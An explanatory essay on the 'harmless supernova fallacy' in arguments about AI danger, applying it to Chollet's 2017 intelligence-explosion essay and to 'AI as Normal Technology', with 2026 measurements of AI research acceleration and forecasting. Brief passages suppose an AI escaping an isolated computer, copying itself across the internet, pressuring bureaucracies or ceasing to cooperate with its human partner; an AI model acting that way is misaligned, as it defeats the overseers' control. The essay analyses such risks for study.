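# The harmless supernova fallacy in dismissals of AI danger

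## The six forms of the fallacy and a test for them

The harmless supernova fallacy is the mistake of inferring that something is harmless, manageable or unimportant from a premise that is equally true of a supernova, the explosion of a star. For example, someone might argue that a candle is safe because it releases a finite amount of energy. A supernova also releases a finite amount of energy, so the argument must be flawed, even if the candle is safe. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and people use it mainly in arguments about AI.

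Yudkowsky explained the idea in *Harmless supernova fallacy*, a short page on the website Arbital. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography dates the page to 2017. That same year, Yudkowsky used the label against François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Arbital was a wiki for explaining difficult subjects. Alexei Andreev recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that Yudkowsky brought him the idea for it around the summer of 2014. The plan was to build a successor to Wikipedia. By the time the project ended in 2017, contributors had written a good deal about mathematics and about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. The old site later began to fail. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong moved Arbital's public pages there, including the supernova page.

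AI does not appear on that page. The examples concern heat, stars and bombs, and the page is under the heading "Fallacies". Anyone who applies it to AI therefore has to check that the comparison holds.

Yudkowsky defines the fallacy broadly, as any argument that someone could use equally well to show that "almost any physically real phenomenon" is harmless, manageable, safe or unimportant. The word "manageable" extends the definition to people who admit that a thing is dangerous but say existing methods will cope. Yudkowsky considers most such arguments cases of two older mistakes, the false dichotomy and the continuum fallacy. The false dichotomy is treating two options as the only ones when others exist. The continuum fallacy is inferring that two things do not really differ because intermediate cases connect them. For example, removing a single hair never seems to make a man bald, but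 it would be a mistake to conclude that no men are bald. One reader objected in a comment that the combination of these mistakes did not deserve its own name.

### The six forms

"Bounded, therefore harmless" repeats the candle argument. The speaker reasons that infinite energy is physically impossible, so a supernova's energy is finite and a fireproof suit should be enough protection. The premise is true of every physical thing, so it can't distinguish dangerous things from harmless ones. The speaker assumes that anything finite is harmless and ignores finite quantities large enough to be dangerous.

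Yudkowsky had met a version of this argument about AI long before he wrote the Arbital page. In *That Alien Message*, a story he posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in May 2008, an Earth full of Einsteins works out the physics of another universe from a few pictures, which arrive one bit per second as stars flicker. The moral is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, could learn a great deal from very little data. He writes that people sometimes tell him a finite amount of data sets a theoretical limit on what anyone can deduce. He agrees, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But thirty halvings bring a billion possibilities down to about one, and the first picture in the story holds about 4.2 million bits. Many of those bits are redundant, but his characters still come nowhere near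 the limit. A commenter objected that the people in the story succeed because they already know a physical world of their own, while a new AI might have nothing similar to compare its data with. This is a better objection because it addresses how much a mind could learn, not just whether a limit exists.

The "continuous" form starts from the fact that temperature rises smoothly, without heat ever becoming a different kind of thing. The supposed conclusion is that people need only improve the heat-resistant materials they already have, a problem engineers understand well. This is a plain example of the continuum fallacy, because a method can stop working partway up a smooth scale. Arbital uses the proverb "Quantity has a quality all of its own" to make this point. Tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, at about 3,400 °C, and not far above that engineers run out of solids to improve.

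The "varying" form argues that because a supernova would heat some places less than others, people should move to a cooler one. In Yudkowsky's version, they move to a part of the Earth that is farther from the Sun. He doesn't give this mistake an older name. Temperatures do differ, but survival depends on how hot the coolest place is. Near a supernova, even that place is far too hot, so there is no "survivable valley", as he puts it.

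Yudkowsky also calls the "mundane" form "straw superpower", after the straw man, a weak position that a speaker invents for an opponent to refute it. The speaker says that some ignorant people believe a supernova can burn through time itself, and concludes that because it cannot, everyone will be fine. The correction is accurate, but an explosion can kill everyone on a planet while leaving time intact. The false dichotomy is between godlike and harmless. People can easily make this argument sincerely, because some people usually do hold the exaggerated belief, and correcting them feels like settling the matter.

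The "precedented" form looks the most respectable of the six. Humanity already has thermonuclear weapons, which fuse light elements and give off enormous heat. The speaker reasons that governments have regulated these weapons and kept them away from terrorists, so they can presumably do the same with supernovas. The speaker leaves out the difference in scale. A NASA caption reprinted in Centauri Dreams' *‘Shielding Swarms’ & SETI Observables* (2016) puts a supernova at 10^28 megatons, or "a few octillion nuclear warheads". Arms control also relies on regulating the people who own bombs and the factories that make them, which wouldn't work for a star because nobody owns one.

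Yudkowsky classes the precedented form as a case of the continuum fallacy, and also of reference class tennis and the noncentral fallacy. A reference class is the set of past cases people use to predict how a new case will go. In reference class tennis, one side says the new thing belongs with earlier weapons, the other says it belongs with asteroid impacts, and they have no rule for deciding which class fits. The noncentral fallacy is treating an unusual member of a category as if it were typical, such as putting tomatoes in a fruit salad because a tomato is a fruit. Hydrogen bombs and supernovas can always be put in some common category, but that doesn't make the safeguards for one work on the other.

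The last form is "undefinable, therefore harmless". Someone using it might point out that a Greenlander may call 295 kelvin (about 22 °C) warm while someone from the equator calls it cool, and that nobody can say exactly when a shining sun becomes a supernova. They conclude that the whole idea is confused, so nobody need worry about it. Yudkowsky replies that an ordinary fire can burn people who have no good definition of "hot". He mentions in a note that the line between a shining star and a runaway explosion is in fact sharp, but he doesn't rest his case on it. This is sensible, because a reply that depended on a sharp boundary would fail for every danger whose boundaries really are blurred, and "superintelligence" may well have blurred boundaries.

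### The substitution test

Each of these arguments starts from what kind of thing a supernova is and concludes how much harm it can do. That conclusion needs a size premise, a claim about how large the danger is compared with what people can withstand or control. Speakers often leave this premise unstated, either because they have never thought about it or because they find it too obvious to mention. Yudkowsky's definition suggests a way to expose it, which is to replace the feared thing with "supernova" and see whether the argument would prove a supernova harmless. A careful version of this substitution test has six steps.

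1. Write the argument as one premise and one conclusion, keeping close to the speaker's words. "Physics limits what any AI can do, so AI is no great danger" will serve as an example.
2. Substitute: "Physics limits what any supernova can do, so a supernova is no great danger."
3. If the premise has stayed true and the conclusion has turned false, the argument is invalid as it stands, and the next job is to name the size premise that would repair it. If the premise has turned false, stop, because the argument does not commit this fallacy and needs some other kind of answer.
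4. Look for the size premise in the rest of what the speaker wrote. A sentence on its own often commits the fallacy when the essay around it does not.
5. If the premise is there, judge it on the evidence, as one would judge any claim about quantities.
6. Report a verdict on the argument and leave the danger open. A person can argue badly that a candle is harmless, and the candle is no more dangerous for it.

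The missing premise is different for each form, and it helps to know in advance what to look for.

| Form | What the speaker would have to add |
|---|---|
| Bounded | The limit lies below the level that people can withstand or control. |
| Continuous | Present methods, suitably improved, go on working up to the level that the thing will reach. |
| Varying | The low points are low enough to survive, and people can get to them. |
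| Mundane | Nothing short of the miraculous power would do serious harm. |
| Precedented | The new case is close to the old one in size, and in whatever made the old one controllable. |
| Undefinable | Wherever one draws the boundary, everything inside it is small enough to handle. |

The comment thread under *That Alien Message* is a good place to practise the test, because its readers were arguing about AI without the supernova fallacy in mind. One of them, replying to a remark about not trusting oneself to set limits on a superintelligence, listed processor power, memory and the laws of physics as limits. The first step of the test is to write down the conclusion about harmlessness, and this comment has none, so it isn't an example of the fallacy, even though it sounds like the bounded form. The commenter was in effect asked whether anyone could name a limit, and named several.

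Another commenter on Overcoming Bias expected control to pass from humans to AI gradually, and found that reassuring. Gradualness alone fails the substitution, since a process can build up slowly and still end in an explosion. But the commenter also thought that by the time an AI could eliminate people, it would be obvious to the AI that they posed no threat to it. That premise is about motive, and stars have no motives, so the repair that step 3 calls for need not always concern size. A critic can still dispute the premise, for instance by pointing out that an AI might want the land and energy that people use whether or not it feared them, but that would be an ordinary disagreement about what such an AI would do.

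The clearest example of an argument that doesn't commit the fallacy came from a commenter who proposed keeping an AI on an isolated computer behind encrypted lines and was certain that it could not get out. Nobody can put a supernova behind an encrypted line, so the premise becomes false at step 3 and the test ends there. The proposal may still be bad. Someone else in the thread had already argued that no defence is safe against something that can out-think the people who designed it, just as no firewall is safe against determined hackers. Which of them was right depends on facts about security, not on the supernova comparison.

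### A sound argument that a supernova is harmless

Some supernovas are provably harmless. The light from an explosion spreads over a growing sphere, so each square metre at distance d receives E/(4πd²) of energy, where E is the total energy of the light.

A round figure for E, on the cautious side, is 10^42 joules. *SIGNS OF LIFE* (Stuart, 2023) reports that a supernova shines for a time as brightly as 10 billion Suns. At that rate it would give off 10^42 joules in about three days, and supernovas stay bright for weeks. The book also puts the total energy released at what the Sun will emit in its 10-billion-year life, which is roughly 10^44 joules. This is a hundred times the figure used here because most of the energy leaves in forms other than light. The 10^28 megatons in the NASA caption equal about 4×10^43 joules, which is close enough to that total for explosions on this scale.

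A supernova at the Sun's distance, 150 million kilometres away, would deliver about 3.5×10^18 joules to each square metre facing it, as much as full sunlight would deliver in some 80 million years. The Earth as a whole would receive about 4.5×10^32 joules, roughly twice the energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity. This energy is finite, as claimed in the bounded form of the fallacy, but the fireproof suit would not protect its wearer.

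The formula also provides the numbers missing from the varying form. Moving from the near side of the Earth to the far side adds less than 13,000 kilometres to the distance and lowers the energy per square metre by about 0.02 per cent, ignoring the shade of the Earth, which would soon be destroyed. At Neptune, thirty times as far away, the energy per square metre is 900 times lower, but it still equals 90,000 years of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

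In 1987 astronomers watched a real supernova, SN 1987A, explode about 168,000 light years away. If we assume it released the same 10^42 joules of light, the formula gives about 0.03 joules per square metre, which sunlight delivers in less than a thirty-thousandth of a second. The two explosions are equally finite, equally continuous with a candle flame and equally unable to burn through time. They differ only in distance, which changes the result by a factor of about 10^20. Someone who says "SN 1987A did us no harm, because at that distance almost none of its energy reached us" has given a sound argument. It passes the test because the premise is no longer true if we substitute a supernova at the distance of the Sun.

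A size premise has to cover every way the thing can do harm, and a calculation that looks sound can still measure the wrong quantity. Supernovas produce X-rays and fast particles as well as light, and astronomers think that at a few tens of light years these could badly damage the ozone layer, which shields life from the Sun's ultraviolet light. Someone who calculated only the light could miss this danger and call 30 light years a safe distance, because the formula gives about as much light there as twelve minutes of sunshine. The size premise does cover every harm for SN 1987A, which was more than five thousand times farther away than that.

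## The charge against François Chollet in 2017

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the newest far exceeds human abilities. In late 2017 Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered on 6 December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He says at the outset that he is judging Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an explosion will happen. He then goes through the essay one quotation at a time and brings up the harmless supernova fallacy at four points.

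Chollet starts from the idea that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings. Children who grow up in the wild can no longer learn a language when they return to other people. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have faced few intellectual challenges. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, tools and institutions, and that a superhuman brain placed in the modern world would probably achieve no more than a smart human does.

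He then argues that self-improvement is common and slow. Factory robots help to make better factory robots, empires use their armies to gain the resources for larger ones, and investors reinvest their profits. Sooner or later another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or an opposing force arises, and progress is roughly linear or levels off in an S-shaped curve. His main example is science. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. The numbers of software developers and transistors have grown exponentially, yet he finds computers only incrementally more useful than decades ago.

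### The four charges

Yudkowsky first mentions the fallacy in reply to Chollet's claim that nobody can raise an agent's intelligence indefinitely by tuning its brain, any more than a factory can raise its output indefinitely by speeding up the conveyor belt. Chollet argues that a mind also needs a body, an environment and an upbringing suited to the problem. Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem. But "some" could mean three days or three decades, and he refers readers to the bounded form of the fallacy for the leap from "some" to "enough to slow things down a lot". The substitution test supports him, because a star also needs the right conditions to explode, usually including at least eight times the Sun's mass and millions of years of burning, but its core then collapses in about a second.

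The missing premise about size is that an AI would need so much experience, or would get it so slowly, that it could not pull far ahead of people. Chollet says something like this elsewhere, writing that our environment is currently the bottleneck on our intelligence. His evidence for it is thin. The example of feral children shows that a mind needs experience, but not how much. Chollet also observes that people with very high IQs don't take over the world, but they differ from other people far less than an AI might. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster.

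Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show how little experience a general learner may need. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is full of patterns, so a method that looks for patterns does well in it. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The rule starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule's estimate will be close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips, and the same rule would work for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. Most problems are much harder than this, so the example doesn't establish how much experience an AI would need, but it does show that a learner can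 depend entirely on its environment and still learn fast.

The second charge concerns Chollet's argument about civilisation. He writes that the recursive loop "has been in action for a long time", because people keep improving the tools they think with, and that better brains will affect it no more than earlier technologies did. Yudkowsky responds here only by quoting Arbital's paragraph on the precedented form, about regulating supernovas like hydrogen bombs. The size premise is that AI will speed up the loop no more than writing or computers did. Chollet supports this premise in the next passage, where he writes that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. If he were right, better brains would add little. Calling the argument a harmless supernova fallacy therefore can't refute it, and Yudkowsky goes on to dispute the claim about bottlenecks directly.

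He calls Chollet's examples of robots, empires and investors another instance of the precedented form of the fallacy. He says that if "recursively self-improving" only means that growth feeds further growth somewhere in a system, such systems are everywhere, but the neutrons multiplying in a nuclear weapon also fit the description. Money at 5 per cent interest doubles in about 14 years, while the neutrons in a fission bomb double in roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. Both grow exponentially, so we learn very little about a feedback loop's speed from knowing that it exists. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI progress that explodes, progress that only speeds up by some multiple, and gains that soon fizzle out.

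Chollet's argument also needs the premise that AI's self-improvement loop will run at about the pace of his examples. He supplies it when he writes that self-improving systems tend to show linear or S-shaped progress in practice. This is a prediction from a reference class, and a critic can fairly ask why the class includes empires and savings but leaves out epidemics and chain reactions.

Yudkowsky's last charge is the weakest. Chollet writes that even if one part of a system can improve itself, other parts will become bottlenecks and "antagonistic processes" will squash the improvement. Yudkowsky answers that smart agents often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. He then grants that no mind can expand faster than light or use more atoms than there are, and adds that treating this as a reason not to worry "would be"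 the bounded form of the fallacy. But in the passage he is answering, Chollet doesn't mention the speed of light or tell anyone not to worry. Chollet's argument already includes a premise about size, which may be false, that bottlenecks will take hold long before an AI runs out of atoms.

All four charges also share a problem. The fallacy is about whether a thing is harmless, whereas Chollet argues that an intelligence explosion won't happen. Similarly, astronomers who say the Sun has too little mass to become a supernova aren't saying that supernovas are harmless. To apply the test to Chollet, one has to ask instead whether his premises would also prove that stars never explode. The charges about experience and self-improving systems still hold under this version of the test, because exploding stars also depend on their conditions and belong to a large class of hot things that mostly burn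 steadily. But these charges then show only that his premises leave the speed of AI progress open. Even if Chollet were right, his essay would not settle whether AI is dangerous, because an AI that improved steadily could still become dangerous.

### Is progress linear?

Most of Chollet's case depends on his claim that progress is linear. This is a quantitative claim, and refuting it takes evidence. A simple equation helps show what the two men disagree about. Let X be the ability of AI systems, and suppose it grows at the rate kX^r. If r is 0, growth is linear. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and k sets the doubling time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is what people usually mean by an explosion. Chollet thinks feedback pushes r up and friction pushes it back down to about 0.

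Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. Yudkowsky's quickest counterexample is world GDP, which has come close to doing so in recent decades, growing at around 3 per cent a year and doubling in about 23 years. This refutes the general claim, but growth at that pace is far too slow to be an explosion. Yudkowsky "broadly" agrees that recent progress in science has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, and brains that have to start from scratch in every generation, and doesn't expect these problems in a single unified AI. He cites the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. The game suggests that people pool their brainpower inefficiently, but it is weak evidence about why physics slowed down.

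AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, is a better example for Yudkowsky. In 2017 it taught itself Go in three days, without studying any human games, and became far stronger than any human player. This counts against the idea that a single system can't surpass knowledge that a civilisation took centuries to build up. But the program played about 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, which was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and with little computing power. An AI testing a new drug would have to wait for patients to respond. AlphaGo Zero also did not design its own successor, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim it was self-improving AI.

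To test the claim that brains were never a bottleneck, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster. They live in a simulation where they can use computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because the researchers would often be waiting for their programs to run. He also guesses that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times faster would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5. If these guesses are right, both brains and computers hold progress back, and brains do so more. Yudkowsky had no data to support the numbers, but they shift the argument from whether bottlenecks exist to how much they slow progress.

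Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, took a middle position on the blog Windows on Theory. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains why some individuals change history, citing the sad case of the prodigy William James Sidis. He also shared much of Chollet's picture of intelligence as something that people build up with tools. But he rejected the essay's title and, unlike Chollet, thought that scientific progress was accelerating, because scientists use its results to make more progress. For instance, physicists run computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. Barak sided with "the alarmists" about technology whose behaviour people can't fully predict, but doubted that it helps to think of algorithms as a new species.

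### Measurements from 2026

Researchers now have data on some of these questions, much of it from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart with far longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

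Models do less well where success is hard to check. Newsroom America describes a trial in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Time horizons also seem to be much shorter in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's scale with two AI companies' internal figures, at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Judgement and messy real-world work could therefore become bottlenecks of the kind Chollet described, even while models improve quickly at coding.

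METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on the feedback loop. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and estimated that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

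These findings count against the claim that brains were never a bottleneck. AI added a great deal of research labour, and the pace of progress roughly doubled even though the growth of compute did not speed up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour makes little difference unless compute growth also speeds up. He still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later.

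The findings also allow a rough check on Yudkowsky's guess about faster researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, starts from the doubled pace of progress. Because progress also comes from training compute, she estimates that algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour. This implies that labour has sped up 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because the easy ideas also run out faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. By the same rule, researchers who worked 1,000 times faster would improve algorithms about 32 times faster, which is not far from Yudkowsky's 50. This supports him only loosely, because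 the rule is an assumption. Chollet's friction also appears in the calculation, since a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress.

METR has also measured the gain from a newer model directly, though on a single task, in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants tried to make a training script run faster, using either a newer or an older Anthropic model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

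None of this shows that an explosion has begun. A single doubling in the pace of progress could be the start of compounding or a one-time step up. To tell which, researchers would need to see whether progress speeds up again as models improve, without faster growth in compute. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation with compounding gives superintelligence within a year, but also that AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at its new pace. Davidson thinks the evidence favours acceleration but "could go either way". People are also still involved in improving AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as neither here yet nor inevitable. So far this fits Chollet's prediction that people and AI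 would improve AI together, though he expected a much steadier pace.

Outsiders can't check the evidence that bears most directly on Chollet's argument about bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

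## Testing the arguments of 2025 and 2026

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes one of the most widely discussed cases that people can keep AI under control. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. The group later replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

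Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and worry that it will increase inequality and wipe out some occupations. But they conclude that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". Their case therefore fits Yudkowsky's definition, which covers arguments that a thing is manageable. In a later guide in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

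### Electricity and the internet

"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that it will change the economy over decades, slowly enough for institutions to adapt. This size premise is false of a supernova, whose effects don't depend on adoption, so the argument passes the substitution test. If the essay had argued only that people coped with earlier technologies and will therefore cope with AI, it would have committed the precedented form of the fallacy and failed the test, since people have also coped with every earlier explosion.

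The main evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" is historical. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it. The paper also reports a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

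The AI Futures Project objects that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such figures often mix risky uses with harmless ones. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

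This dispute resembles the varying form. AI will spread through some sectors much more slowly than others, and a slow sector is a little like a cooler part of the Earth. It offers safety only if harm stays in the sector where it starts. A hospital that refuses to use AI avoids the mistakes AI would have made there, but is still exposed to a cyberattack by someone else's AI. The essay doesn't infer safety from unevenness alone, so it doesn't commit this form of the fallacy either, but its evidence about hospitals and courts is of little use for judging the fastest adopters.

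The AI Futures Project expects the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. METR found that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that at least one AI company has adopted AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it means their size premise doesn't cover every way AI could do serious harm.

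Narayanan and Kapoor also play reference class tennis, answering one comparison with another, but they give a reason for their choice. In response to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, they argue that nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a country that neglects reactor safety suffers most of the damage itself. This argument depends on whether damage from an AI accident would also stay local. It probably would if a diagnostic tool failed in one country's hospitals, but it might not if an AI agent escaped and copied itself across the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss that case separately as a problem of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developer's or user's intent.

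### Gradual automation of AI research

One example of the continuous form in the essay is a remark about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, without "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved". The AI Futures Project agrees, because its own model contains no discontinuities, only curves that grow very fast. But it argues that continuous growth can still be dangerous, and compares it to Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

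The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual change must be safe. Gradual progress is reassuring only if we also assume that people can respond fast enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor say, however, that their argument for slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In the guide they explain that self-improvement is not the crux for them, because an AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. For example, it would still need regulators to approve a new medical device. Anyone who quotes the remark about gradual automation as their reason for feeling safe is quoting it out of context. They do concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

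The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligence could also overcome many of the outside obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. So the two sides mainly disagree about how much an AI could do about the limits on it, and the shape of the growth curve matters less.

### Is superintelligence too vague to worry about?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that intelligence is not well defined, especially as a comparison between species, and that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The AI Futures Project answers with *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human.

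The AI Futures Project gives similar examples about size. A jumbo jet is larger than a human, even though someone could raise several objections to the comparison. One is that size has no single definition, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. Another is that if size means weight, a hot-air balloon might have a negative size. A third is that a person and the train they are standing on are together in some sense larger than either alone, so perhaps machines can only ever add to human size.

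The parody is a kind of substitution test that replaces intelligence with size. It shows that a word can be vague in the middle of its range but clear at the ends. We may not be able to say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but both were more intelligent than a tree shrew. The parody can't show that machines will become much more intelligent than people.

The essay would commit the undefinable form if it stopped at the claim about vagueness. Instead, it replaces "intelligence" with "power", the ability to change one's environment, and restates the worry as the possibility that AI will gain more and more power as it becomes more capable, until people lose control of it. The essay accepts that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but disputes that people have to let capable systems become powerful. That objection does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

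A more doubtful claim is that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". This resembles the parody's person standing on a train. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Such a team is as strong as its AI, but the person contributes almost nothing and would be in trouble if the AI stopped cooperating. The claim therefore supports human control only in fields where people still add something.

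### The human limit in forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the bounded form when they argue that people still add something in most fields. They expect that in many areas some error is irreducible, because the world is partly random, and that humans are already near the limit. For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

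It would be the bounded form of the fallacy to say only that prediction has limits, but the paper adds an important premise about size, that the limit is close to present human performance. According to the paper, controlling AI becomes "much more tractable" if AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI. The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and monitoring can work while AI is near the human level, but doubts that it will stay there.

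It also argues that there is no reason to place the limit on forecasting at the human level. The fastest human runs at about 25 miles an hour, far below the physical limit on speed. Each supposed ceiling on forecasting has turned out to be too low. Someone looking for the ceiling in 1980 would probably have chosen professional pundits, by 2010 individual "superforecasters" (the people with the best records in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research), and by 2020 teams of superforecasters.

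Narayanan and Kapoor respond in the guide that they never meant a fixed number. Better polls make elections easier to predict, and people forecast well because of their tools and training, not their biology. They argue that forecasting is unlike chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage. They think a trained team with fairly simple tools can already extract nearly all the useful information in the available data. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to refute, since they also expect AI to make the human forecasters better.

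#### How the forecasting prediction stands

The forecasting website Metaculus has run the most direct test. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 round, in which 173 AI bots answered 297 questions on subjects such as elections, petrol prices and company filings. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared 99 couldn't affect the selection, and then combined their forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

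On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table translates each season's average score into an example in which the professionals gave the true outcome a 70 per cent probability. The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

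| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but nine had done so in spring.

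A second source of evidence is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to use statistical extrapolation to make the comparison. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, points out that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common. His firm, Good Judgment, sells human superforecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Metaculus's contest avoids this problem, though Hatch adds that its professionals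 are not superforecasters in his firm's sense.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identified another weakness in the result on market questions. ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price, which is already a good forecast made by other people. Dominus found that, after allowing for the number of entrants tested, none had reliably beaten the price it was given by 11 August 2026. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system may therefore rank high on these questions mainly by leaving the market price unchanged when it is already a good forecast.

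The prediction has held so far. AI has caught up with skilled humans without meaningfully outperforming them, though many of the questions in these contests were not about geopolitics. We would also see a tie if AI were about to overtake people. The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only one more point by summer. That last change was well within the noise, and one season is too short to tell whether AI is starting to plateau near the human limit.

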